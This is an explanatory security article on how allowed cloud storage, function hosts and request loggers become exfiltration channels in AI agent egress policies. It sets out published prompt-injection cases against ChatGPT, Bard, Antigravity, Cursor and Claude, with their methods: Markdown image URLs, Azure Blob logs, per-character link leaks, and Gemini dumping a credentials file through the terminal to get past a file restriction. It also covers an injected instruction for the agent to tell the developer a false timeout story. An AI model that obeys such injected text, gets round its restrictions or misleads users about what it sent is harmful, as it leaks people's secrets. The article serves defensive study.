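# Cloud storage, serverless hosts and analytics collectors as hidden egress points in agent network policies

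## How an allowed service can carry data out

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by running shell commands, opening web pages or executing code it has written. Organisations often run agents in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files they can touch and which machines they can contact. An agent's egress policy is the set of rules for its outbound connections. The policy is usually an allowlist, which permits named destinations and blocks all others. A coding agent's allowlist might include the registries it installs libraries from, a code host such as GitHub, the model provider's API, and a few cloud services the project depends on.

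Many allowed destinations serve many customers at once. A cloud storage service keeps all its customers' files behind one family of addresses, and almost anyone can sign up. Each customer's account, bucket or project is a tenant. Unless its author was careful, an allowlist entry for the service permits traffic to every tenant, including one an attacker has just opened. If the agent sends company data to that tenant, the attacker gets the data even though the policy worked as written. Security researchers call this unauthorised transfer of data out of an environment exfiltration.

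### From a command to the proxy's decision

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a convenient example because Anthropic documents its sandbox for shell commands in detail. A sandboxed command cannot reach the network directly. All its outbound traffic has to pass through an egress proxy, a server that runs on the same machine but outside the sandbox. On Linux, the command runs in a separate network namespace, a private network stack with no link to the outside. On macOS, the operating system by default blocks all connections except the one to the proxy.

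When the agent downloads a file over HTTPS, common tools such as curl, npm and git read the proxy's address from environment variables that Claude Code has already set. The tool then sends the proxy a CONNECT request, which names a host and requests a tunnel to it. The proxy checks the hostname against its allowed and denied domains and always refuses a denied host. If the host is on neither list, the user may get a prompt or, under a stricter setting, the proxy refuses and the tool receives a 403 response. If the hostname passes, the proxy looks up its network address and opens the tunnel, unless the name leads only to the local machine or similar local addresses. A tool that ignores the variables, as most database drivers do, can't connect, even to an allowed host.

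GitHub's firewall for agents works in much the same way, using the open-source proxy Squid. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, Squid checks a blocklist, then the allowlist, and rejects everything else with a 403 error. This order lets an administrator permit `*.example.com` while blocking `internal.example.com`. The asterisk is a wildcard that matches every subdomain of example.com, including any created after the administrator wrote the rule.

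So the decision to allow a request depends almost entirely on the hostname. HTTPS encrypts each request with the TLS protocol, but the client normally sends the hostname unencrypted in its opening message, and GitHub's proxy reads it there without decrypting anything. The path, query, method (whether the request reads or writes), API key and body are all encrypted. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* warns that a proxy can neither see nor modify this content unless it intercepts TLS. Without interception, downloading a public library from a host and uploading a customer database to it differ only in the size and timing of the traffic.

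The proxy checks a hostname that the client supplies, and the request may go to a different site. Some large hosting networks serve many sites from the same machines and choose between them using a second hostname inside the encrypted request. In domain fronting, the client shows the proxy an allowed hostname and puts a different one in the encrypted request. Anthropic acknowledges that code in its sandbox could reach unlisted hosts this way.

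TLS inspection closes much of this gap. The proxy decrypts the traffic, applies its rules to the full request, and re-encrypts it before forwarding. The administrator has to run the proxy outside the agent's container, install its certificate in the agent's trust store, and route the traffic through it. GitHub's comparison of the two modes lists domain filtering under both but path filtering only under inspection, which gives up end-to-end encryption.

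Decrypting traffic does not by itself filter it. Claude Code has an experimental setting that makes its built-in proxy terminate TLS so that the proxy can insert real credentials into requests. Anthropic states that this setting adds no content filtering. An administrator who turns it on without writing further rules permits the same destinations as before.

The proxy also restricts only the traffic it handles. Claude Code's web-fetching tool runs outside the shell sandbox, and the sandbox's list of allowed domains does not limit it. One agent can therefore have two or more egress policies, and a strict policy for shell commands is weak evidence that the others are strict.

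### Why the allowlist has to hold when the model fails

Prompt injection is the main reason for these network policies. An attacker plants instructions in content the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a repository's README, and the agent follows them as though its user had written them. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which tests AI systems by attacking them, treats injection through such content as the primary threat to coding agents. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists pull requests, git histories and the agent's own instruction files among the places where planted instructions can also appear.

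Classifiers that screen incoming text do not usually catch well-developed prompt injections, according to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), because spotting them is about as hard as spotting a lie. The paper reproduces one such attack, an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. The email was written as an ordinary follow-up about a restructuring and told the assistant that it had authorisation to submit an employee's details to a compliance system. In testing, the attack worked half the time with one particular user request. OpenAI also reports that most attempts to extract secrets from ChatGPT fail because the model refuses, but that is a weak guarantee for an agent that reads hostile text all day. OpenAI advises designing the system so that a successful manipulation can do only limited damage.

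The allowlist is one such limit, and it does not depend on the model's judgement. A proxy that blocks the attacker's server does so even if the model has fallen for the trick. NVIDIA's team counts egress control among its mandatory measures. In *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026), PromptArmor, a security company that assesses AI vendors, calls the domain allowlist the primary defence against exfiltration over outbound web requests. An allowlist also helps when there is no attacker. GitHub cites surprising behaviour by its Copilot agent, as well as malicious instructions, as a reason to restrict the agent's internet access.

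How much protection an allowlist gives depends on which domains are on it. Anthropic warns in its deployment guide that the agent can send data to any domain on the proxy's allowlist, and concedes in a comparison of sandbox environments that any setup with network egress can still leak whatever the agent can read. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a successful prompt injection inside the sandbox as "fully isolated", but this is true only as long as the attacker cannot read anything at an allowed address.

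### Data in a read request

An agent that only reads from the web can still leak data. To fetch a page, a client sends a GET request containing the page's address, which includes the host, the path, and often a query string after a question mark. The client can write nearly anything into the path and query string. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that websites commonly record requested addresses in their server logs and analytics. If an injected instruction leads the agent to put private text in an address, that text is in the log once the request arrives, even if the server returns an error. Loading an image or previewing a link is enough to send such a request. The user may not notice, because the leak need not appear in the conversation.

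A read-only rule can't fully stop an agent from sending data out, because the address in a request can carry data too. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a setting for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that restricts requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, the methods that aren't supposed to change anything on the server. The setting is worth having because it blocks ordinary file uploads, and an address holds far less text than an upload does. But it doesn't limit the agent to a single request, so the agent can spread more data across several addresses.

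OpenAI also points out that redirects weaken lists of trusted sites, because a link can start on a reputable domain and forward the visitor to another. Any check that looks only at the first link will miss the redirect. Redirects matter less for a proxy that checks every connection, because the client has to open a new connection to reach a new host, and the proxy checks that name too. OpenAI has since changed ChatGPT's link check to examine the exact address rather than the site, though small leaks remain possible according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*.

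### Rehberger's three conditions

Embrace The Red is the blog of Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who has spent several years on leaks of this kind. In Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* he lists what an attacker needs:

1. a site that the product permits;
2. a GET request that can carry data to that site;
3. a way to view the data that the site received, for instance in a log file.

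He met all three with an Azure Blob storage account of his own, whose logs he could read.

The third condition, that an outsider can read what arrives, mostly determines which allowed services can carry data out. Everything on an allowlist meets the first condition by definition, and almost any web server meets the second because it accepts a GET request with extra text in the address. Many sites fail the third, and Embrace The Red's *AI Domination* gives GitHub as an example. ChatGPT could browse there and could have put data into the addresses it requested. But only Microsoft, GitHub's owner, can read the server logs, and GitHub offers developers no interface that shows them what came in, so Rehberger had to look for another host.

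PromptArmor nevertheless lists github.com as an exfiltration risk, and both assessments are right because they concern different agents. PromptArmor is considering an agent that can write to GitHub, so an injection could induce it to upload data to a public repository. ChatGPT in Rehberger's tests could only send GET requests. The second condition therefore depends on the agent. For one that runs shell commands, it should cover every kind of request the policy allows, and a wider range of requests gives an outsider more places to look for the data.

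An egress point is a permitted destination where someone outside the organisation, other than the company that runs the service, can read what the agent sends. That company's staff may well be able to read the logs, but the organisation accepted this when it chose the supplier. The concern is that a stranger with an account on the service could read the data. A supplier's good reputation is therefore weak evidence that a destination is safe. Microsoft is a highly reputable host, yet Azure Blob storage still met all three conditions.

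### Where the request names the tenant

The practical approach is to allow the organisation's own tenant on each shared service and block all others. Blocking shared services entirely would solve the problem but make most agents useless. Whether a rule can single out one tenant depends on where the tenant's name appears in the request. There are three possibilities, illustrated here with an invented customer called Acme.

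The hostname may include the name that identifies a customer's storage. Acme keeps its reports at `acme-reports.storage.example`, and another customer's files sit at a different hostname under `storage.example`. An ordinary rule that lists Acme's full hostname can tell the two apart without decrypting traffic, except in cases of domain fronting. A wildcard entry for `*.storage.example` allows both. PromptArmor often sees developers make this mistake. To let an agent reach one Amazon or Azure storage location, they permit `*.amazonaws.com` or `*.blob.core.windows.net`, under which any customer of those clouds can register a resource.

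Some services put the account name in the URL's path or query instead of the hostname. For example, Acme's feedback form is at `forms.example/acme/feedback`, and a stranger's form is on the same host under a different path. Without TLS inspection, the proxy can read only the hostname, so it must allow both forms or block both. PromptArmor gives a real example, `docs.google.com`. Companies allow it for their own documents, but it also hosts Google Forms, where an attacker can create a form and read the submissions. To allow one account and block others, the proxy must inspect the traffic and apply a rule to the path or query, whichever contains the account name. GitHub's documentation includes such a rule, which limits repository requests to a single organisation.

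Path rules can go wrong in the same way as hostname rules. One sample pattern in GitHub's *Network Permissions* has a wildcard where the repository's owner and name go, followed by "issues". This restricts the agent to GitHub's issues function, but not to particular owners' repositories.

Exfiltration is hardest to block when a service identifies the account only by the credential. Acme's agent saves notes by sending them to `api.example/v1/notes` with Acme's API key, and the service files each note under the account that owns the key. An attacker can include their own key in the injected instructions. The agent then sends Acme's data to the same host and path with the same method, but the service files the note under the attacker's account. Rules on hostnames or paths can't distinguish the two requests, so the proxy has to decrypt the request and check the key against those Acme has approved.

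Anthropic recommends a proxy that holds the credential and adds it to outgoing requests, mainly so that the agent has no secret to leak. This design can also keep requests inside the right tenant, but only if the proxy removes or rejects any key the agent adds. Claude Code's credential masking gives the agent a placeholder and replaces it with the real key on the way out. This masking doesn't change an attacker's key, because a request carrying that key contains no placeholder to replace.

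A service may also accept a tenant's name in more than one part of a URL. If Acme's storage is reachable at both `storage.example/acme-reports` and the longer hostname, an exact entry for that hostname limits the agent to Acme's storage only if plain `storage.example` is not also allowed.

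## ChatGPT's link check and the logs of Azure Blob storage

ChatGPT can show an image in its answer by writing the image's web address in Markdown, a plain-text formatting language. The user's browser fetches the image as soon as the answer appears, without a click, so an injected instruction can leak private text by making the model include it in the address.

Johann Rehberger reported this leak to OpenAI in early April 2023. He also reported it to Microsoft, whose Bing Chat had the same weakness. According to Embrace The Red, Microsoft fixed Bing Chat that May with a Content-Security-Policy header, which restricts where a page may load images from. OpenAI took until December and chose a different kind of fix.

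### The check of December 2023

OpenAI's fix was a check called url_safe. Before displaying an image, ChatGPT's web page sent the image's address to an OpenAI server, which replied whether it was safe. If it was unsafe, the page didn't fetch the image, so the attacker received nothing.

OpenAI didn't publish the criteria for its link check, so Rehberger tested it himself. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, he describes trying to leak each of the 36 letters and digits through its own image address. Nine got through, enough to send the word "hi" to his server, one letter per request. The image for "a" on his site passed and the one for "d" failed, and he couldn't tell why. He guessed that the check might look addresses up in Bing's index.

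In *21st December 2023*, a post on his software blog, Willison (2023) found it odd that OpenAI had added a check instead of blocking all images from outside domains. Outsiders could easily have verified a block. The check, url_safe, in effect gave companies using ChatGPT an allowlist that they could neither read nor edit. It also ran in the web page, so each of OpenAI's apps needed its own version. The iPhone and Mac apps had none until September 2024.

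### A log that the attacker owns

Rehberger next looked for a host that url_safe accepted and whose incoming requests he could read. The simplest of several he found was Azure Blob storage, Microsoft's cloud file storage service. A new storage account gets its own hostname under `blob.core.windows.net`, and its owner can view a log of the requests it receives. Rehberger opened an account and had ChatGPT send requests there, and the data appeared in his log.

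Rehberger disclosed this to OpenAI in early October 2024 and presented it at Black Hat Europe, a security conference, as the last step of a longer attack. The victim asked ChatGPT to look at a GitHub issue, a page in a public bug tracker, that Rehberger had written. The page made ChatGPT save a standing instruction in its memory, which carries facts between conversations. ChatGPT then fetched new instructions from other GitHub issues whenever the victim started a conversation. Rehberger could send instructions through GitHub but had no access to its logs, so he used the storage account to collect the victim's data. After the victim had ChatGPT open the issue once, everything they told it from then on was at risk.

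Rehberger reported that `windows.net` and `apache.org` passed the check and that he could inspect server logs on both. He asked OpenAI to publish its list of safe domains and to let enterprise customers manage it.

### Chat histories and API keys

The Azure route still worked in 2025, and it could expose more data because OpenAI had given ChatGPT a chat history feature. This feature places material from past conversations in the system prompt, the text a model receives before the user's first message. Rehberger showed that an injection could copy that material into an image address at his storage account. The victim only had to ask ChatGPT to summarise a web page or read a PDF that Rehberger had prepared. The system prompt also contained saved memories and data about how the person used ChatGPT, which an injection could send out in the same way. According to Embrace The Red, Rehberger asked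 OpenAI several times over the month before publication whether it had fixed the problem, and received no update. He published the demonstration without the injected text.

At the Black Hat conference in August 2025, researchers from Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, showed a related attack on Connectors, a feature that lets ChatGPT search a user's Google Drive, SharePoint, GitHub and other services. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes a document with instructions hidden in tiny white type. When the victim uploads it and asks for a summary, ChatGPT instead searches the victim's Google Drive for API keys, the secret strings that programs use to log in to services, and puts them in an image address.

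Zenity's researchers first pointed the image at a public service for testing web requests, but url_safe rejected it. They then stored an ordinary picture in an Azure Blob account and connected the account to Log Analytics, Azure's tool for collecting and searching logs. ChatGPT displayed the picture, and the log entry for the request contained the victim's keys.

Zenity calls this a zero-click attack because the victim clicks nothing after uploading the file. The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data* reports that sharing a document with the victim was enough, but Zenity's step-by-step account supports only the narrower claim that the attack works once the victim uploads the file. Needing an upload offers little protection, since people often give ChatGPT other people's documents. More importantly, Zenity's attack had the model search the victim's files for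 something worth stealing, whereas Rehberger's earlier demonstration took text that was already in the model's prompt.

### Why url_safe accepted the address

In effect, url_safe treated every customer's storage account under `windows.net` as safe because of Microsoft's good reputation. Neither demonstration needed a flaw in Azure, so Microsoft had nothing to fix. Both relied on request logging, an ordinary feature that storage customers use to see who downloads their files and to trace errors.

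url_safe may have examined more than the domain. In *HackedGPT*, published in November 2025, the security company Tenable inferred from its own tests that the check also considered the subdomain, the parameters in the address and the conversation so far. That list may describe a later version than the one Rehberger first tested. In 2023 the check refused a harmless picture on Rehberger's little-known site, but in 2025 it accepted an Azure address with API keys attached, probably because a trusted domain outweighed everything else.

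Tenable found a similar weakness involving `bing.com`, which always passed the url_safe check. Bing's search results link to `bing.com` addresses that forward visitors to the listed sites, so any site in Bing's index has a Bing address that url_safe would accept. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* records that Tenable sent OpenAI a full report on 10 December 2024 and received an acknowledgement the same day. Tenable asked for updates six times, the last on 4 March 2025, and then published with the problem unresolved.

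Azure was the more efficient of the two channels. Nobody can alter Bing's forwarding links, so a link can't carry text the attacker didn't know in advance. Tenable's researchers had to get a page into Bing's index for each letter of the alphabet, then have ChatGPT load the pages in sequence to spell out a word. An Azure address accepts any text after the question mark, so a single request could carry a set of keys.

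### When the Azure route closed

OpenAI's posts of January and March 2026 about its link check don't mention Azure, and the dates for the repair come from outside researchers. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025) reports that OpenAI told Tenable in July 2025 that it had improved the behaviour of "safe_url", presumably the same check. That message concerned a different flaw, in which a link to ChatGPT could contain a prompt that ran as soon as someone opened the link.

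The best evidence that OpenAI fixed the Azure problem comes from Rehberger, who writes on Embrace The Red that the company added further protections around August 2025 and that these stopped the attacks he had shown at Black Hat, including the one using the storage account. He found the vulnerability and has criticised OpenAI's slowness for years, so he has little reason to flatter the company. But his date is approximate. Zenity presented its attack the same month, and its write-up doesn't give the date of its test or mention a fix.

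The Bing route probably still worked after the July change. Tenable reported in November that it had worked with OpenAI to fix some of the vulnerabilities it found, and that several still affected ChatGPT 5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. One of Tenable's demonstrations on that model used the url_safe bypass to send private information to an attacker's server.

### A rule about the exact address

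OpenAI explained its newer approach in a blog post and an accompanying paper in January 2026. ChatGPT may fetch an address automatically only if that exact address is already known to be public. OpenAI keeps an index of public addresses, built by a crawler that finds pages by following links and has no access to conversations or accounts. Before an agent loads an address, the system checks the index. If the address isn't there, the system either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user.

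The rule works because an address in the index existed before the model could put anything into it. Zenity's picture had a plain address, which a crawler might well have recorded. The same address with a victim's API keys added would not be in the index, because it didn't exist until ChatGPT wrote it. The check can reject it without anyone deciding whether to trust Microsoft or a particular Azure customer. Redirects also become less dangerous, because a site that forwards the visitor elsewhere can pass on only what it received, and an address from the index contains nothing from the conversation.

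OpenAI claims only that a public address is "much less likely" to contain a user's private data. As Rehberger understands the system, there is also an exception for addresses that the user types into the chat, which count as safe for that session. This is reasonable, since people expect ChatGPT to open the page they ask for, but it assumes that the user wrote the message, and Tenable's ready-written prompts show how that assumption can fail. Tenable doesn't report testing whether an address in such a prompt also passed the check, and OpenAI has since added protection against prompts that submit themselves.

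The rule works well for an assistant that reads public pages but much less well for a coding agent. Programs constantly build new addresses, for example to look up a customer record or request the second page of a list, and none of these would be in a public index. An organisation running a coding agent still needs an allowlist that separates its own storage account from anyone else's.

### Leaking one character at a time

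An attacker can still extract information by controlling which public addresses the model opens. Suppose the attacker has 36 indexed pages, one for each letter and digit. The attacker uses the injection to make the model open the page for the first character of the secret, then the page for the second, and so on. Each address is public and contains nothing private, but the attacker can read the secret from the order of visits in the log. Rehberger described this trick in 2023, and by his account OpenAI's paper acknowledges that it still works.

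Radware, another security company, used a version of it against an earlier OpenAI defence. By September 2025 ChatGPT would open a link only exactly as it had received it, with nothing added to the end. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes an email that contained a full set of ready-made links, one per character. When the victim asked ChatGPT to do something with their Gmail account, ChatGPT read the email and spelled out private data by opening links. The requests left from OpenAI's servers before the victim saw any answer. Radware reported the attack on 26 September, and its timeline dates OpenAI's fix to 16 December 2025. According to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, a press report, ChatGPT now opens links from emails only under certain conditions, such as when the link appears in a well-known public index.

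That requires the attacker to get pages into an index first, which is fairly easy. Tenable did it with Bing, and Rehberger points out that anyone with a larger blog probably has 36 indexed pages already.

The link check helps mainly by limiting how much data each request can carry. Choosing one address out of N conveys at most log₂ N bits, which for 36 pages is about 5.2 bits, or one character. A 40-character API key therefore takes 40 requests, or 20 if the attacker has 1,296 pages (36 × 36) and assigns one to each pair of characters. Through the old Azure route, the key would have needed a single request. The check is a large improvement for long documents but a small one for short secrets, because a six-digit login code takes six requests and the answer to a yes-or-no question takes one.

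Rehberger suggests stopping the agent from opening the same address twice in a session, or saving the first response for a few minutes and reusing it. Either would interfere with the theft of any secret that contains a repeated character. But Radware's improved version already used a separate link for each character in each position so that the attacker could recover the order, which means no address needs to repeat. The attacker would need 1,440 pages instead of 36 for a 40-character key, which is probably little more than a nuisance.

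It is less clear how reliably models carry out such long instructions. *Silent Egress* (2026), which tested attacks on a local system, found that splitting a secret across several requests can evade defences that inspect each request alone. Splitting also cut the study's leakage score by 73%. However, Radware reported a 100% success rate for its improved attack on ChatGPT, and the company that handles OpenAI's bug reports reproduced the attack. These were different systems, and the ChatGPT result is more relevant here. The pattern of traffic is probably a defender's best signal, since producing an ordinary summary shouldn't require opening dozens of pages on one obscure site.

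### Asking the user to approve

An address that fails the check may still load if the user agrees. The warning OpenAI published in January says the link isn't verified and may share conversation data with a third party, then shows the address and offers to copy or open it. In March OpenAI said the system, now called Safe Url, either shows the user the information that would be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. The same mechanism covers page visits in Atlas, OpenAI's browser, and in Deep Research, its tool for long research tasks.

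Asking the user to approve a link is a weak defence in the Azure case. The user sees `windows.net`, a Microsoft domain, and url_safe wrongly accepted links on the same evidence. The rest of the address may not help, because an attacker can have the model encode the data to look like the random identifiers in many ordinary links. Showing the user the decoded data would be better, if the system can decode it. The injection may also control the text around the link, which could then describe the link as opening the report the user asked for.

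OpenAI argues that strict lists of trusted sites produce frequent warnings, which teach people to click through them. This objection applies equally to its own dialog, and neither post gives a figure for how often users approve a flagged link. When an agent works unattended overnight, nobody is there to answer the dialog, so blocking the link is the only safe response.

OpenAI also offers a stricter setting, Lockdown Mode, that removes some of these choices. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for business and institutional plans in February, and the company began extending it to personal accounts in June. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT browses only saved copies of pages, so browsing sends no live request outside OpenAI's network. That should also stop the character-by-character leak through browsing, because the attacker's log never records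 a visit. Users also can't approve network access for code that ChatGPT writes in Canvas, its editing workspace. Lockdown Mode disables Deep Research and agent mode, which is a major drawback.

Connected apps can still leak data in Lockdown Mode, and OpenAI doesn't promise that exfiltration is impossible. OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* advises administrators not to let ChatGPT write to an app, even a trusted one, unless they can confirm that an attacker won't see the result. Asking whether an attacker could see the result of a request to `windows.net` would have exposed the Azure problem in 2023. Lockdown Mode also leaves network access in Codex unchanged, so it doesn't fix an overly broad Codex allowlist.

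## Google's function host and webhook.site as request loggers

An attacker who collects data through Azure Blob storage depends on a log that Microsoft keeps for its storage customers. A function host gives the attacker more control because it runs a customer's code on every request to a web address, without the customer having to manage a server. The attacker can decide what to record, where to forward it and what to send back. Google runs such a service on `script.google.com`, so any rule that permits all of Google's domains permits it too.

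### Bard and Google Apps Script

In September 2023 Google gave Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, access to users' Gmail, Drive and Docs through a feature called Extensions. Bard also displayed Markdown images, so it had the same weakness Rehberger had reported in ChatGPT and Bing Chat that spring. An attacker could share a document containing instructions with a user who hadn't asked for it. If Bard later read the document while answering a question, the instructions could make it write part of the conversation into an image address.

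A Content-Security-Policy, the same defence Microsoft had added to Bing Chat, already stopped Bard's page from loading images from Rehberger's own server. Anyone can read this policy because the browser receives it with the page. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard* describes how Rehberger found `*.google.com` and `*.googleusercontent.com` among the permitted sources and looked for a way to receive requests at those domains.

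Rehberger settled on Google Apps Script, which automates Google's office programs much as macros do in Microsoft Office. A user can publish a script so that it runs whenever someone opens its URL. Rehberger's script copied any text attached to the URL into a Google Doc that he owned. He found a setting that let callers run the script without logging in.

Second Thoughts' *Anatomy of a Hack* explains that Google uses an identifier in the URL path to determine whose script to run. The hostname is the same for everyone, so Bard's rule could not distinguish Rehberger's script from Google's own pages. Bard was harder to manipulate than earlier chatbots, and Rehberger had to include worked examples of the URL he wanted. His tenth version made Bard send the first 20 words of the user's conversation.

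Rehberger reported the problem on 19 September 2023. A month later he asked about progress because he wanted to show the attack at a security conference, and Google confirmed that it had fixed the problem. The Content-Security-Policy hadn't changed and images still appeared, so Rehberger guessed that Google now filtered the image URLs to keep conversation data out of them.

If he was right, the repair protected only Bard. Apps Script still accepted requests from anyone, as Google designed it to, and any other product that trusted `*.google.com` was still exposed. Google Colab, a service for running Python notebooks in the browser, still trusted Google's domains in 2024. Embrace The Red found that Colab showed a confirmation page before opening other links but skipped it for Google's own domains, including Apps Script. That leak was less serious than Bard's because it required the user to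 click a link.

Rehberger doesn't report the Bard attack working after October 2023. Researchers have since found other ways to get private data out of Gemini, including the three flaws described in Tenable's *The Trifecta* (2025), all now fixed.

### Antigravity and webhook.site

Google released Antigravity, a code editor built around agents, in November 2025. Its main agent, which runs on Gemini models, can pass a task to a subagent that operates a web browser, for instance to check how a half-built application looks. An allowlist controls which addresses the browser may open, and PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* reports that the default list included webhook.site.

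A webhook is a request that one service sends to another to announce an event, such as a completed payment. Developers use webhook.site to inspect these requests, and anyone can create an address there and see what is sent to it. An attacker using Azure or Apps Script has to set up logging, whereas webhook.site does this automatically. OpenAI's link check had rejected a similar service when Zenity tried one, so Google's default was looser on this point.

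PromptArmor's attack started with an integration guide for an Oracle accounting product, the kind a developer might find online and give to the agent. Halfway down, in one-point type, the guide contained instructions to send code and credentials to a tool that would help explain the integration. The tool did not exist, and the address given for it was a webhook.site page that PromptArmor was monitoring.

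Gemini collected code and then looked for the project's Amazon Web Services (AWS) keys, which were in a `.env` file. Antigravity's file-reading tool could not open this file, because by default the agent may not read files that a project excludes from version control. Gemini printed the file in the terminal instead. It then built a URL containing the keys and the code, and had the browser subagent open it.

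The attack required the user to have the browser tools switched on. Otherwise, PromptArmor used the settings that Antigravity recommends during setup, which let the agent decide when to ask for approval. A user watching the conversation could have stopped the attack, but Antigravity encourages people to run several agents at once in the background, and PromptArmor reasonably doubts that anyone reviews every action.

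Removing webhook.site from the browser allowlist would probably have interrupted this attack. According to Google's *Allowlist / Denylist*, the browser asks the user before it opens an address that isn't on the list. Removing the site would not have made Antigravity safe, though, because the allowlist covered only the browser. PromptArmor found three more ways to get data out without the browser tools. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* describes a page-fetching tool that runs without approval, as well as the familiar leak through Markdown images. Gemini had also just used the terminal to get past a restriction on files, and it might have been able to send the data from there too.

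### Google's response and the current settings

PromptArmor published the attack without reporting it privately, reasoning that Google evidently knew of the risk because Antigravity already warns new users about data exfiltration. Willison (2025), in *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, adds that Google's page for security researchers listed leaks through the browser agent as a known issue. Google paid no rewards for reports of it and was working on fixes. A Hacker News commenter quoted the page as saying that the agent is cautious with sensitive files but that "there's no enforcement".

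Some of these problems predate Antigravity. Google had paid about $2.4 billion to license the code of Windsurf, another editor. Embrace The Red says that Rehberger reported the page-fetching and image leaks to Windsurf's makers in May 2025. He speculates that Antigravity's release caught Google's security team off guard.

It is harder to establish whether webhook.site is still on the default list. Agentpedia, an unofficial guide, stated in spring 2026 that it was, and reported that researchers at the security company FireTail had used webhook.site that March to receive source code stolen through Antigravity. This is weak evidence of what Google ships today, but developers can check the allowlist because it is a text file on their own machines. If webhook.site is there, they should delete the entry rather than narrow it, since few agents need a public request logger.

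Antigravity also has a denylist, stored on Google's servers, which overrides the user's local allowlist. Google could therefore block webhook.site for everyone without changing anyone's allowlist. However, the denylist is for dangerous and malicious addresses, and webhook.site may never qualify because it is a legitimate testing service.

Organisations that get Antigravity through Gemini Enterprise, Google's business subscription, have separate controls. Google Cloud's *Configure AI developer tools settings* describes a setting called Allowed URLs, which is empty by default and blocks nothing while empty. Once an administrator adds an address, the browser agent can open only listed addresses. The setting applies only to the browser agent. By default, the agent also runs terminal commands without asking and its sandbox is off, so filling in Allowed URLs alone leaves the terminal unrestricted.

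### When the receiver can answer

In the Bard attack, the reply from Rehberger's script hardly mattered, because the user's browser had requested an image and the response never reached the model. When an agent fetches a page itself, the reply becomes part of its input. An attacker who controls the receiver can then use one permitted host both to collect data and to send further instructions.

In August 2025, Zenity demonstrated a simple version of this attack on Cursor, another code editor with an agent. According to Willison, the instructions arrived in a customer support message, which the target company's systems automatically turned into a ticket for its developers. The instructions were to find a login token in the code and send it to an address under `azurewebsites.net`, where Microsoft hosts customers' functions and web applications. If the site returned "OK", confirming delivery,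 the agent was to tell the developer only that a timeout had occurred and was now fixed. The attack worked at least some of the time. Cursor called the problem a known issue and advised users to connect only to tools that read trusted content.

Storage can also deliver instructions, as Rehberger showed by using GitHub issues against ChatGPT. But the attacker has to write a stored page in advance or keep editing it by hand, whereas a function can tailor its response to each request, for example by requesting any data still missing.

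In an attack that Willison described in July 2026, Ayush Paul got Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to reveal its user's name, home city and employer through the pages it requested. Claude's page-fetching tool could not open addresses that the model had made up, but it could open links on pages it had already fetched. Paul's site claimed that Claude had to identify its user by browsing an alphabetical directory, one letter at a time, and each page supplied the links for the next letter. His server showed the trap only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person who checked the site would have found nothing odd. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it has since stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages.

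Paul's server was on his own domain, which a strict allowlist would have blocked. The same program would run just as well on a function host, where a wildcard allowlist entry could let the agent's requests through. A function can also forward the stolen data to any other server. The agent's egress policy doesn't apply to that second connection, so blocklisting the final destination doesn't stop the transfer.

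If the logs show that an agent contacted an unknown function, the security team should investigate what data left and treat everything the agent did afterwards as possibly the attacker's work.

### Hostnames of the main function hosts

Each large cloud provider gives a new function a default address under a domain that all its customers share. In the table, angle brackets mark the parts that differ between customers or locations.

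| Service | Default hostname | Where the tenant appears | Wildcard that admits every customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Lambda function URLs | `<id>.lambda-url.<region>.on.aws` | Hostname, as a random identifier | `*.on.aws` |
| Amazon API Gateway | `<id>.execute-api.<region>.amazonaws.com` | Hostname, as a random identifier | `*.amazonaws.com` |
| Google Cloud Run | `<service>-<project number>.<region>.run.app`, or an older form ending in `.a.run.app` | Hostname | `*.run.app` |
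| Google Cloud Functions | `<region>-<project>.cloudfunctions.net` | Hostname, with the function's name in the path | `*.cloudfunctions.net` |
| Azure Functions | `<app>.azurewebsites.net`, or a newer form with a random string and a region | Hostname | `*.azurewebsites.net` |
| Cloudflare Workers | `<worker>.<account>.workers.dev` | Hostname | `*.workers.dev` |
| Google Apps Script | `script.google.com` | Path | `*.google.com` |

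Apps Script is harder to restrict than the others because the proxy has to inspect the path. For the others, allowlisting the full hostname of the organisation's own function is enough. Apps Script also returns text replies by redirecting the caller to `script.googleusercontent.com`. Blocking that host may keep the attacker's reply from reaching the agent, but the script will already have received the data.

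The AWS entries are easy to get wrong because Amazon uses two parent domains. `*.amazonaws.com` allows every customer's API Gateway and the storage buckets that PromptArmor warns about, but it doesn't cover Lambda function URLs. An administrator whose agent can't reach a Lambda function may add `*.on.aws`, which opens a second shared domain. Limiting a wildcard to one region helps very little because an attacker can choose the same region.

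Amazon's random identifiers also make the allowlist harder to review, because a reviewer can't tell whether a function belongs to the organisation without looking it up in the organisation's AWS account. A comment beside each entry, naming the function and its owner, saves the next reviewer the lookup.

Google's newer Cloud Functions run on Cloud Run and can have an address under both `cloudfunctions.net` and `run.app`, and the agent needs only one of them. Azure hosts ordinary web applications and functions on the same shared domain, so allowing `*.azurewebsites.net` also admits many sites unrelated to the reason for adding it.

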